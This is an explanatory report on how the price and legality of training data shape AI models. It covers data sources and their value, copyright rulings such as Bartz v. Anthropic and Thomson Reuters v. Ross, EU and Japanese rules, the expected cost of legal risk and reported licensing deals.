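# How the price and legality of training data shape what AI models can do

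## Where training data comes from and how its cost could change a model

Training data is what an AI model learns from. For language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, it is mostly text and computer code. Developers copy much of it from the public web. They also license it, buy it, collect it from their users, pay people to write it and generate it with other models. Their choice of sources depends on what the law allows and what they can afford. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies over the copying, many website owners now refuse to allow it, and a market for licences has developed. It is much less clear how much any of this changes the finished models. A model trained without newspapers may be worse at something people care about, or it may learn the same things from other sources.

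### What a model learns from at each stage

Models process text as tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns to predict each token in a very large corpus from the ones before it. It acquires most of its grammar and factual knowledge in this stage. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and carry out tasks, using much smaller collections of worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

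Most developers do not publish what they train on, even for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that releasing a model's weights does not mean releasing its data. The detailed figures come from a handful of projects that release everything, including Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's pretraining mix as 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from program code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. The team had far more web text than it wanted and used about a third of the web documents left after cleaning. Code was scarcer, and the team trained the model on its stock of code about three times over.

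Between pretraining and post-training, the team ran a shorter stage, called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. Other models generated more than half of that text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure.

As a rule of thumb, Ettinger and colleagues used data in pretraining only if there was enough of it to affect a model at that scale, and kept small, valuable collections for midtraining. The same set of textbooks could therefore have almost no effect in pretraining but a considerable one in midtraining. Prices follow this division. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that volume drives value in pretraining, while curated collections for post-training command a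 premium.

### Ways of obtaining data

**Open web crawls.** A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Few developers need to start by running their own, because the nonprofit Common Crawl has been archiving the web for years and gives the results away. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Turning these archives into a training corpus takes work. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls and had 9.7 billion left after filtering and removing duplicates. Newcomers can avoid much of this work by using datasets that others have already cleaned. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens described in *Motif 3* (2026) came from datasets that the chip maker NVIDIA had cleaned and released.

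So price is hardly an obstacle here, and the main limit is law. A site can opt out of AI training through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages named crawlers may fetch. Common Crawl also publishes a register of the legal opt-out requests it has received. There is a dispute over how well it keeps paywalled articles out of its archives. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that the archives hold millions of articles that readers normally pay for, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl called several of the magazine's claims false and misleading.

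A **training licence** is paid permission to use content for training a model. The main limit on licensing is the fee combined with the labour of negotiating. Meta tried to license books from publishers but gave up because it was harder than expected, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a lawsuit against the company. Even a large licensed archive can be a small share of a model's training data. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) list every source behind Soofi S, a model that the German government funded. They licensed an archive of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade periodicals, which supplied 1.3% of the tokens in the mix for the first and longest phase of training.

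**Purchased copies.** A developer can buy an ordinary copy of a book and digitise it. The copy is cheap, so whether developers can use this route depends on the law. One US court accepted training on books that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had bought, but not on books it had taken from pirate sites (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, *Market Design for AI*, 2026).

**Users' own data.** Companies that run a chatbot or a social network can use their terms of service to claim the right to train on people's conversations and posts. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas treat this as an implicit exchange of data for a free or subsidised service. Privacy law and consent formally limit what companies can use. New entrants also have few users, so in practice they can get little data this way.

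A developer can commission data that does not yet exist. It typically pays experts an hourly rate, plus a fee to the platform that recruits and checks them. Price is almost the only limit on this kind of data.

**Generated data.** Synthetic data is training data that a model writes from scratch or produces by rephrasing existing text. The main limit on its use is technical. The Soofi team ran short of good German text, so it repeated the best tenth of one web collection more than eight times and machine-translated English web text into German. A single translated collection made up about 59% of the German text in the second training phase. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* that synthetic data is only as good as the real data behind it, and that models repeatedly trained on model output can degrade. Translation also doesn't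 add local information that the source lacks, so an American web page translated into good German won't contain news from Thuringia.

### From a rule to a different model

The argument that data rules matter has three steps. First, a rule or a price changes which data a developer uses. Second, only if no substitute contains the same knowledge, that change alters the model's capability profile, meaning its strengths and weaknesses across subjects and tasks. Third, a weaker profile, or the expense of avoiding one, changes who can compete.

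A restriction on data may not end up changing a model, because any step in between can fail. If a site opts out today, developers may already hold archives of its older pages, and some crawlers ignore the opt-out signal anyway. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the stock of existing material from the flow of new material. A new restriction mainly limits the flow, so it should most affect recent text and developers who have no old copies.

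There is little doubt that training data can change what a model does well. Soofi S has the same architecture as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and had a comparable amount of training on long texts. Yet on a test that asks for the most frequent words in a very long input, Soofi S scored about 3% at 256,000 tokens and above, while the NVIDIA model scored 60 to 64%. Droste and colleagues attribute the difference to their data mix, which lacked the generated retrieval exercises that NVIDIA had included. No law or price kept them from using those exercises, so the case shows only that missing data can weaken an ability.

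Losing access to training data changes how developers rank against each other only if it affects them unequally, either because some can pay for the material and others cannot, or because some copied it before access was restricted. Cooper and colleagues add that legal uncertainty favours firms with large legal teams, and they worry about exclusive licences that keep content from other developers. However, most of the licences that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected are non-exclusive, so a rival with the money could usually have licensed the same content.

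### Why substitutes decide the outcome

The effect of losing a source depends mostly on whether other sources contain the same information. If fifty news sites report the same election result and one opts out, a model can still learn the result from the other forty-nine. But if the only publisher of a repair manual for an industrial turbine opts out, the corpus loses the settings in that manual, even though the manual may be shorter than the fifty articles combined.

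*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance* (2026) sorts a corpus into groups of interchangeable items, where a group contributes its full value *v* if at least one of its items is present. An item's leave-one-out value is the performance lost by removing it alone. This is zero for every item in a group of two or more and *v* for an item with no duplicate. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a small example in which only the one isolated data point has any leave-one-out value. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result, instead gives each of *m* interchangeable items *v*/*m*, so each of fifty news sites carrying the same story gets credit for a fiftieth of it.

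The difference between the two measures matters for policy. Leave-one-out values are right when a single site opts out, but they mislead badly when a whole industry does. If fifty sites carry the same story, each has a value of zero and the values sum to zero, but a model that loses all fifty sites loses the story. The exact zero is an idealisation, because real documents overlap only in part and a fact may need to appear several times in the training data before a model learns it.

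Some evidence on real text comes from small test models that the Soofi team trained before the main run. The team trained each one on about 100 billion tokens and deliberately varied only the non-English part, which was mostly around 7% of the data. One mix included the licensed news archive and a collection of openly licensed German text. Another replaced both with machine-translated German. The two mixes scored 0.796 and 0.797 bits per byte at predicting German text, where lower is better. That difference is too small to mean anything, because the English scores differed by more (0.800 and 0.810) even though the English data was almost the same. The translated text therefore worked as a substitute for the news archive in these tests. A further mix took all its German from PDFs and scored 0.851, far worse than every other candidate, so PDFs did not make up for the lack of ordinary web pages.

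The tests covered things like grammar, code and mathematics, which a model can learn little about from a regional paper, so I would not conclude that newspapers are useless for training.

Whether other data can substitute for a particular book depends on the task. *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* makes this point about Books3, a collection of pirated books that some developers trained on. Access to Books3 measurably affects how well a model fills in missing words from those books, but that reveals little about how well the model summarises or reasons. A model needs a specific novel to learn who speaks in its ninth chapter, but thousands of other books would do for learning to write a decent summary.

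### Data as an economic good

Training data is costly to create but free to copy, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it. Any number of developers can train on the same file without using it up, unless a law or contract stops them, whereas two developers cannot both have the same chip. Economists call a good that can be shared this way nonrival. Data can still become scarce. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that buyers pay more for exclusive access, and that a dataset loses value as it ages or as test questions leak into it.

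Buyers also struggle to judge a dataset's quality before they pay, because a seller who lets them inspect it also lets them copy it. Sellers of good data therefore find it hard to prove its quality, and buyers hold back for fear of paying for bad data. Legal status is even harder to check, because inspecting a file doesn't show whether everyone with rights in it agreed to the sale. Brokers vouch for the data, which adds to the cost of each deal.

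A dataset's value also depends on what the buyer already has. The fiftieth report of an election adds almost nothing for a developer that holds the other forty-nine. Dai and colleagues describe a creator who sells her work as, in effect, also selling part of other people's. In their model, a dominant buyer that prefers representative material underpays all creators, and underpays the most original ones by the widest margin. The owner of the turbine manual could therefore be underpaid despite having no rivals. This result is theoretical and isn't based on data about actual prices, but it is a reason to doubt that scarce knowledge will always fetch a high price.

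A whole category of documents can matter far more to a model than any single document. A book of 100,000 words comes to roughly 133,000 tokens, about one part in 45 million of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Academic PDFs gave the Olmo team 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens each, and the team relied on these to train the model to handle long inputs. An organization that negotiates for a whole category can therefore threaten to withhold much more than an author who bargains alone. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary of roughly this kind, which would negotiate for creators together and share out the proceeds, though they assume it would have full information and no interests of its own.

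## Finding out whether a source may lawfully be used

Authors and publishers can charge for training data only if the law lets them refuse its use. That depends on how the work was copied and used as well as on the work itself. A US developer can probably train on a novel it bought, but keeping a pirated copy of the same novel could cost it thousands of dollars. Anyone checking a source has to find out how the developer obtained its copy, whether it trained on the copy or only kept it, whether the finished product competes with the source, whether the owner has opted out, and in which country this happened.

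Copyright matters because training involves copying. Downloading, cleaning and storing a work before a model processes it can each create a copy. Copyright protects a work's wording but doesn't stop anyone from restating its facts. Contracts can add other restrictions, as when AI companies' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the companies' outputs.

### The four factors of fair use

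The United States has no copyright exception written for AI training. A developer that copies without permission relies on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying and that judges apply case by case. As Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) set out, the Copyright Act gives four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether it was commercial and whether it was "transformative", meaning that it served a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
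2. The nature of the work. A novel gets stronger protection than a technical manual.
3. The amount copied. Developers usually copy whole works, which counts against them unless their purpose requires it.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work.

Judges weigh the factors together, and the first and fourth usually matter most. The main rulings on AI training differ mostly on what counts as harm under the fourth.

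### How the developer obtained its copy and what it did with it

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It had also bought print books in bulk, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled separately on the downloading and the scanning.

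He held that training on the books was fair use. He considered it highly transformative because the model learned from the books to produce different text, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work. Scanning the books Anthropic had bought was fair use too, since each scan replaced a paper copy that the company destroyed. But he rejected the defence for the pirated books that Anthropic had stored in a permanent library. The company had kept some of them after deciding not to train on them, so it could not justify those copies as a step in training.

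Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers 482,460 works, at about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. It excludes most of the seven million files because they were duplicates or because nobody had registered the US copyright in time. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to withdraw or retrain any model. It also ended the case before an appeal court could review Alsup's ruling on training.

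*Bartz* mostly changes what a developer pays for a book, since buying and scanning a copy is usually far cheaper than negotiating a licence. A news archive available only by subscription is harder to obtain this way, because the subscription terms may forbid copying.

Even the rule on piracy is unsettled. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Meta, too, had downloaded books from pirate libraries. Chhabria reasoned that it had downloaded them for training, so he judged the downloading and the training as one use and found for Meta. His ruling did not address a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them. A developer would be unwise to rely on this more lenient ruling, since another judge may well follow Alsup.

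### Whether the product competes with the source

Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence the authors had presented, but he wrote that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. His reasoning rests on market dilution, the argument that a model can harm authors without reproducing their work. In an ordinary copyright case, the defendant's product contains enough of the original that people buy it instead. Llama reproduced no more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books, even when experts tried to extract them. But if a model is trained on romance novels and then lets people produce thousands of new ones at almost no cost, some readers will buy those instead. Authors then earn less and have less reason to write, which is what copyright exists to prevent. Chhabria expected the harm to be larger for authors of typical genre fiction than for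 well-known authors whose readers look for them by name.

Alsup had rejected this idea. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because teaching children doesn't let a single person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time.

The difficult part is proving that the copying caused the harm. If a model trained only on out-of-copyright novels could write romances that sell equally well, the new books would fill the market anyway, and the copying would not be the cause. An author would need sales figures as well as evidence that training on the copied books made the model better at writing novels. Meta's own tests, in which books raised scores on some benchmarks, are only indirect evidence of that. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* offered almost no evidence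 on either point.

The product in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* competed with its source much more directly. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine for legal questions asked in plain language. It had about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright, but it needed examples of questions matched with good answers. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, has "headnotes", short summaries of points of law that its editors write and link to the passages where the court made them. Ross asked for a licence, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

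Ross then paid a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. According to the appeal court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the memo writers used thousands of headnotes to frame their questions. They paired each question with four to six passages from court opinions and labelled the passages from "great" to "irrelevant". The passages labelled "great" were most often those Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore obtained some of the editors' judgment about which passage answers which question, along with their wording.

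Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross shut down early the next year, saying that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. That was more than five years before the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against it on September 29, 2026. The court upheld a finding that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross had aimed to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She described the use as "minimally transformative at best" in a passage quoted by TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

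Ross lost in the lower court even though it had copied very little of Westlaw's material. At the appeal hearing in June 2026, its lawyer, Mark Davies, put the amount at 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or roughly 22,000. The infringement finding concerned only about a tenth of those. According to the hearing transcript, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, 2026), Davies also said that this small sample had taught the system to answer any sort of legal question. He argued that the lower court had decided the second and third fair use factors in Ross's favor, but those two were not enough to win the case.

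At the hearing, Montgomery-Reeves asked whether Ross could have written its questions from the court opinions themselves, and Davies agreed that it could. Ross therefore had a substitute for the headnotes, though using it would have meant reading and summarising the opinions. The ruling leaves that work to anyone who wants to build a similar tool, but it does not prevent them from building one.

Montgomery-Reeves also limited the opinion by noting that Ross's system was not generative AI, since it returned passages from existing opinions and created no new expression. A chatbot that writes its own answers might do better on the first factor, although it could compete with Westlaw just as directly. Lawyers expect to argue over the difference almost immediately in pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which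 represents rightholders, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

The ruling is a strong precedent against copying a competitor's editorial work to build a substitute for it. It is a much weaker precedent against training a general chatbot on billions of pages, because most of the pages' owners sell nothing like a chatbot.

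### Whether a lost licence fee counts as harm

Under the fourth factor, copyright owners also claim the loss of the fee that the developer would have paid for a training licence. The trial court in *Ross* accepted this claim in February 2025. It considered it irrelevant whether Thomson Reuters had trained its own tools on the data, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025).

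The objection is that this reasoning is circular. If training without a licence is fair use, developers owe no fee and the owner has lost nothing. A court that counts the missing fee as harm has already assumed that the owner was entitled to it. Any owner in any fair use case could make the same claim, so the fourth factor would always favour the owner. Davies made this argument at the *Ross* hearing. He said that Ross had come up with the idea of training on headnotes, and that after every fair use an owner could say, "Oh, I would have done that."

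Judge Emil Bove replied that there was some evidence Thomson Reuters had been trying to do similar things itself. According to the court's opinion, the company had used headnotes to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search feature in Westlaw, though Davies maintained that the feature only led users to other headnotes. If an owner is already using its material this way, it did not invent the market just for the lawsuit.

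In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 case about an oil company's photocopying of journal articles, the appeal court in New York counted lost licence fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Under that test, owners cannot claim lost fees for parody licences, for example, because few authors would sell them. Publishers can now cite many signed AI licences as evidence that a market for them exists.

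Those licences do not fully answer the objection. Some developers sign because they fear losing in court, so the deals partly reflect the uncertainty that the court is supposed to resolve. Others pay for things that fair use would not give them, such as clean files, access behind a paywall or a steady supply of new articles. Estimating how large the market would be without legal pressure requires separating these motives, which can't be done from a contract price alone.

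Both California judges refused to count lost training fees as harm to authors. Alsup held that copyright does not entitle authors to a market for training licences, and Chhabria called the authors' argument circular. This is one reason why market dilution matters so much to authors. The dilution argument is not circular, because it relies on lost book sales, which are a harm whether or not anyone sells training licences.

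### Where the cases against OpenAI stand

The largest group of US cases was still pending in November 2026. Authors and news publishers, including The New York Times, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling their suits together. Williams (2026) reported that same month in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

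The Manhattan court does not have to follow the California judges or the Third Circuit, and the facts before it are different. The Times's complaint gives examples of a model reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word, whereas the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege any copying in the model's answers. OpenAI could therefore lose over what its models produce even if the court finds that training is generally lawful.

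### Whether the owner has opted out

An opt-out has little legal force of its own in the United States. Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the OpenAI cases, rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that ignoring robots.txt counts as bypassing a technical protection. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

In the European Union, whether a developer may lawfully use a source can depend on whether the owner has opted out. The text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for automated analysis, including for profit. Its main condition, which Szpunar (2026) quotes in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, is that the works must be "lawfully accessible", so a developer that copies from a pirate site will struggle to rely on it. A developer that does qualify may keep its copies for as long as the analysis requires.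 The exception does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right to mine the work, and the directive gives machine-readable means as the appropriate way to do this for online content. A separate exception for research organisations has no opt-out.

The directive does not prescribe a format for opt-outs. In December 2025, an appeal court in Hamburg considered a photo agency's website terms, which were written in ordinary English and prohibited automated copying. It found no proof that software could have read them as an opt-out in 2021, when the copying took place. Models have become better at reading since then, so the same wording might count as machine-readable for copying done today.

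Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting opt-outs. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to obeying robots.txt and other widely used opt-out signals. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches the act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

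The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued Google, alleging that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on Like Company's articles and that the chatbot had reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training. Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the judges, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. His opinion does not bind the judges, who were still deliberating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

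Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the training questions. There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he does not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' special right covers. He still said that the text and data mining exception generally permits training, but warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional. A judgment that follows his advice would leave the training questions open for a later case.

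The Advocate General was stricter about articles that a chatbot fetches when a user asks a question. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release in Spanish, describes two ways this could infringe a publisher's right. The chatbot might get around an effective barrier such as a paywall, or its answer might reuse the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Reporting only the facts is allowed. If the court agrees, publishers will have more leverage to sell display licences than training licences. A display licence permits a developer to fetch content when a user asks a question and to show or cite it.

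The argument over licence fees has also arisen in Europe. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), a commentary on the opinion, notes that Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce publishers' income from it. Szpunar nevertheless concludes that the exception covers training. He evidently does not consider lost fees alone enough to rule out the exception, which puts him closer to the California judges than to the trial court in *Ross*.

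Schrepel is more critical of Szpunar's claim that publishers can bargain from a strong position because chatbots need their articles. The opinion itself records that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may rank lower in search results. Google can still base its answers on another publisher's articles. A legal right to opt out is much less useful to a publisher that can't risk losing its search ranking.

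It can also be hard for a publisher to learn that anyone has used its work. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, but under the official template, large companies need to list only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A small news site may never appear on that list, and as Like Company's training claim shows, an owner can do little without evidence.

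### In which country the copying happened

Japan has one of the most permissive rules. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed copying for data analysis, including commercial training, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the expression in the work. Copyright owners have no general right to opt out. The exception does not apply where copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, and government guidance gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Ross's copying of Thomson Reuters's headnotes might therefore have been unlawful in Japan too if Thomson Reuters had been selling them as training data.

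Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed a wider exception that rights holders could opt out of, and musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against it.

A developer can avoid some of these rules by training in another country. In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that the model was not an infringing copy, since it did not store the photographs. Strict national rules can therefore push training abroad without changing which models people in the country use.

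This works only if courts continue to see a model as separate from its training data. A Munich court took a different view in the same month, in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, which counted as copying and fell outside the text and data mining exception. If other courts agree, a model that has memorised protected text could infringe copyright wherever a company runs it. The AI Act's preamble addresses training abroad more directly. Under it, providers should respect EU opt-outs wherever they train, but a preamble has less legal force than the articles.

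### What a legal doubt costs

A developer often has to decide whether to use a source before any court has ruled on a similar case. It can estimate the expected legal cost by multiplying the chance of losing by the number of works and the likely award per work, then adding legal fees.

US law makes the award unusually large. A copyright owner can claim statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. A court normally sets these between $750 and $30,000 per work, but can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The following table applies these amounts to the 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement. The last column gives the expected cost per work for a developer that estimates a 10% chance of losing.

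| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works | Expected cost per work at 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
| $750 (normal minimum) | $362 million | $75 |
| $3,109 (Anthropic settlement) | $1.5 billion | $311 |
| $30,000 (normal maximum) | $14.5 billion | $3,000 |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $72.4 billion | $15,000 |

The settlement was about four times the legal minimum and 2% of the maximum. At that rate, a developer with a 10% chance of losing should be willing to pay up to $311 per book for a licence that removes the risk, before counting legal fees. A developer that took the book from a pirate library and expects a 90% chance of losing should be willing to pay about $2,800. Buying and scanning is appealing because most books sell for far less than either amount.

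The risk is much smaller for most of the web. The owner of a published work can claim statutory damages only if they registered the copyright before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Few bloggers or forum users do this. They can still sue for their actual losses and the developer's resulting profits, but for a single page these are probably tiny. The law also treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so copying thousands of entries from one database may lead to a single award. A registered novel can therefore carry far more legal risk than a web page that improves the model just as much.

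European courts generally base damages on the owner's loss or on the licence fee the developer should have paid, so using a source of doubtful legality usually carries a smaller expected cost there. Even a low expected cost may be too much for a small company, which has to pay lawyers and reassure investors for years before a court decides anything. Ross closed more than five years before its appeal ended, although no court had awarded damages against it.

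## Working out what a source costs

Once a developer knows a source's legal status, it has to decide whether the source is worth the money. A simple rule covers most cases. Use the source if

*V* > *P* + *T* + *qL*

Here *V* is the value of the capability the source adds to the model, *P* is the licence price, *T* is the cost of finding the owners and negotiating with them, *q* is the chance of losing a lawsuit over the source, and *L* is what losing would cost.

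A source's value depends on how good the model would be without it, so the value is small whenever other text contains the same information. It also differs between buyers. A repair manual that exists nowhere else may be worth a lot to a company whose customers run turbines and nothing to one that sells homework help. A developer can estimate the gain by training small models on a sample of the source and extrapolating to full size. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such trials a routine part of data sales, so that buyers know roughly what they are getting before they pay. Developers still mostly guess how much money a higher test score is worth.

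A licence fee often buys more than legal permission. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag points out that an official data feed is more reliable than scraping, which can fail whenever a website changes its layout. A contract also protects the developer from claims that it broke the site's terms of use.

Negotiating costs hardly depend on how much text is licensed. If staff and lawyers' time costs $2,000 per contract, that is negligible in a $50 million news deal, but it adds 40% to the cost of a $5,000 book licence and is far more than anyone would pay for a forum comment.

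The last term is the legal risk, and delay lowers its present cost and makes it harder to estimate. In November 2025, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson expected the US fair use cases to take five or even ten years, according to the transcript in *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (Chayes, Samuelson and Nagaraj, 2026). A developer that discounts future costs at 10% a year would value a payment due in seven years at about half its amount. Losing could cost more than damages, though, because some plaintiffs have asked courts to order the destruction of models trained on infringing copies.

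A licence removes most of the legal risk, so developers rarely face all these costs in full. They compare paying for a licence with getting a copy some other way and accepting the risk. HarperCollins has licensed books at $5,000 each, for example, whereas Anthropic settled with authors for about $3,100 a book. On those numbers alone, even a developer certain to lose would save money by not licensing. If the award were instead the normal statutory maximum of $30,000 a book, a licence would be cheaper once the chance of losing exceeded about 17%, before counting legal fees. Buying and scanning a printed copy is cheaper still, where the courts allow it.

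### Reported prices

Few prices are public. Of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues list, 57 have no published price. They warn that their list is skewed towards large, American and English-language agreements, so it is a poor guide to what a small publisher could get. They put the total for deals with a stated revenue at $677.3 million, but this adds five years of News Corp's income from OpenAI to one year of Reddit's from Google.

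Trade reporters fill some of the gaps for news. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of publishers' deals and lawsuits. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) covers Meta's recent agreements. Rob Kelly, who used to sell licences to magazine articles, has logged 99 deals in a spreadsheet, which he discusses in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

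| Seller and buyer | Material | Reported price | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI | News | $250 million | 5 years | Jia and colleagues |
| News Corp to Meta | News | Up to $50 million a year | 3 years | Davies |
| New York Times to Google | News | $100 million | Not stated | The Media Copilot |
| Times of India's publisher to OpenAI | News | About $5 million a year | Not stated | Tobitt |
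| Indian Express Group to OpenAI | News | About $3 million a year | Not stated | Tobitt |
| Reddit to Google | Forum posts | $60 million a year | Not stated | Jia and colleagues |
| HarperCollins to Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title | Not stated | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| Wiley to a large technology company | Academic publishing | $44 million | Not stated | Jia and colleagues |
| Taylor & Francis to Microsoft | Academic publishing | $10 million | Not stated | Jia and colleagues |
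| Freepik to unnamed AI firms | About 200 million stock images | About $6 million | Not stated | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |

Every source repeats the same figure for the News Corp deal, which works out at $50 million a year. It is less clear what OpenAI got for the money. Sag describes the deal as a fee for access to paywalled articles plus a licence to show summaries of them in ChatGPT's answers, so it would be wrong to treat the whole sum as the price of training data.

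Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts and couldn't sue an AI company for infringing it, so Sag thinks Google and OpenAI are paying Reddit mainly for access to the posts. In the filing for its stock market listing, Reddit put the total value of its data licences at $203 million, over contracts running for two to three years. Most of that money was therefore still to come in early 2024, though Jia and colleagues write that Reddit had already received it all by then.

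Reports give two prices for the HarperCollins licence, $5,000 and $2,500 a book. These are consistent, because Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that the publisher and the author split the $5,000 equally. The licence also limits how much of a book a model may reproduce word for word. Other figures are harder to reconcile, such as those for anonymised patient and genomic data from the health company Tempus. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give $200 million over three years, while Jia and colleagues give $72.8 million.

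The largest sellers evidently kept the right to sell to other AI companies. News Corp and Condé Nast have each made deals with both OpenAI and Meta, and the Associated Press (AP) has made deals with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Prices per item vary enormously. Freepik's images went for two to four cents each, presumably because stock photos are so easy to replace.

### From training licences to display licences

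Kelly told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, he counted training as the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50% of deals, with more of the money going to content that chatbots retrieve to answer questions. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Kelly doesn't think training licences are finished, but several deals from autumn 2026 mainly license content for use in chatbot answers.

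Anthropic signed its first paid deal with a news publisher, the AP, just before the US midterm elections on November 3. Until then it had relied on fair use, and publishers had kept blocking its crawlers. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Claude answered questions on election night with up-to-the-minute polling data credited to the AP. It adds that the original story, in the trade magazine Adweek, does not mention election results or the AP's archive. A Chinese report of the same story, *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (凤凰网, 2026), describes the licensed data as live election results. Neither Anthropic nor the AP has published the terms. Both reports say Anthropic bought current election data to show to users with a credit, and neither mentions training.

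凤凰网 also notes that Claude was badly limited on questions about recent events because it lacked publishers' latest articles. Publishers could therefore put pressure on Anthropic by blocking crawlers from new articles, but not from older ones, which developers may already have copied.

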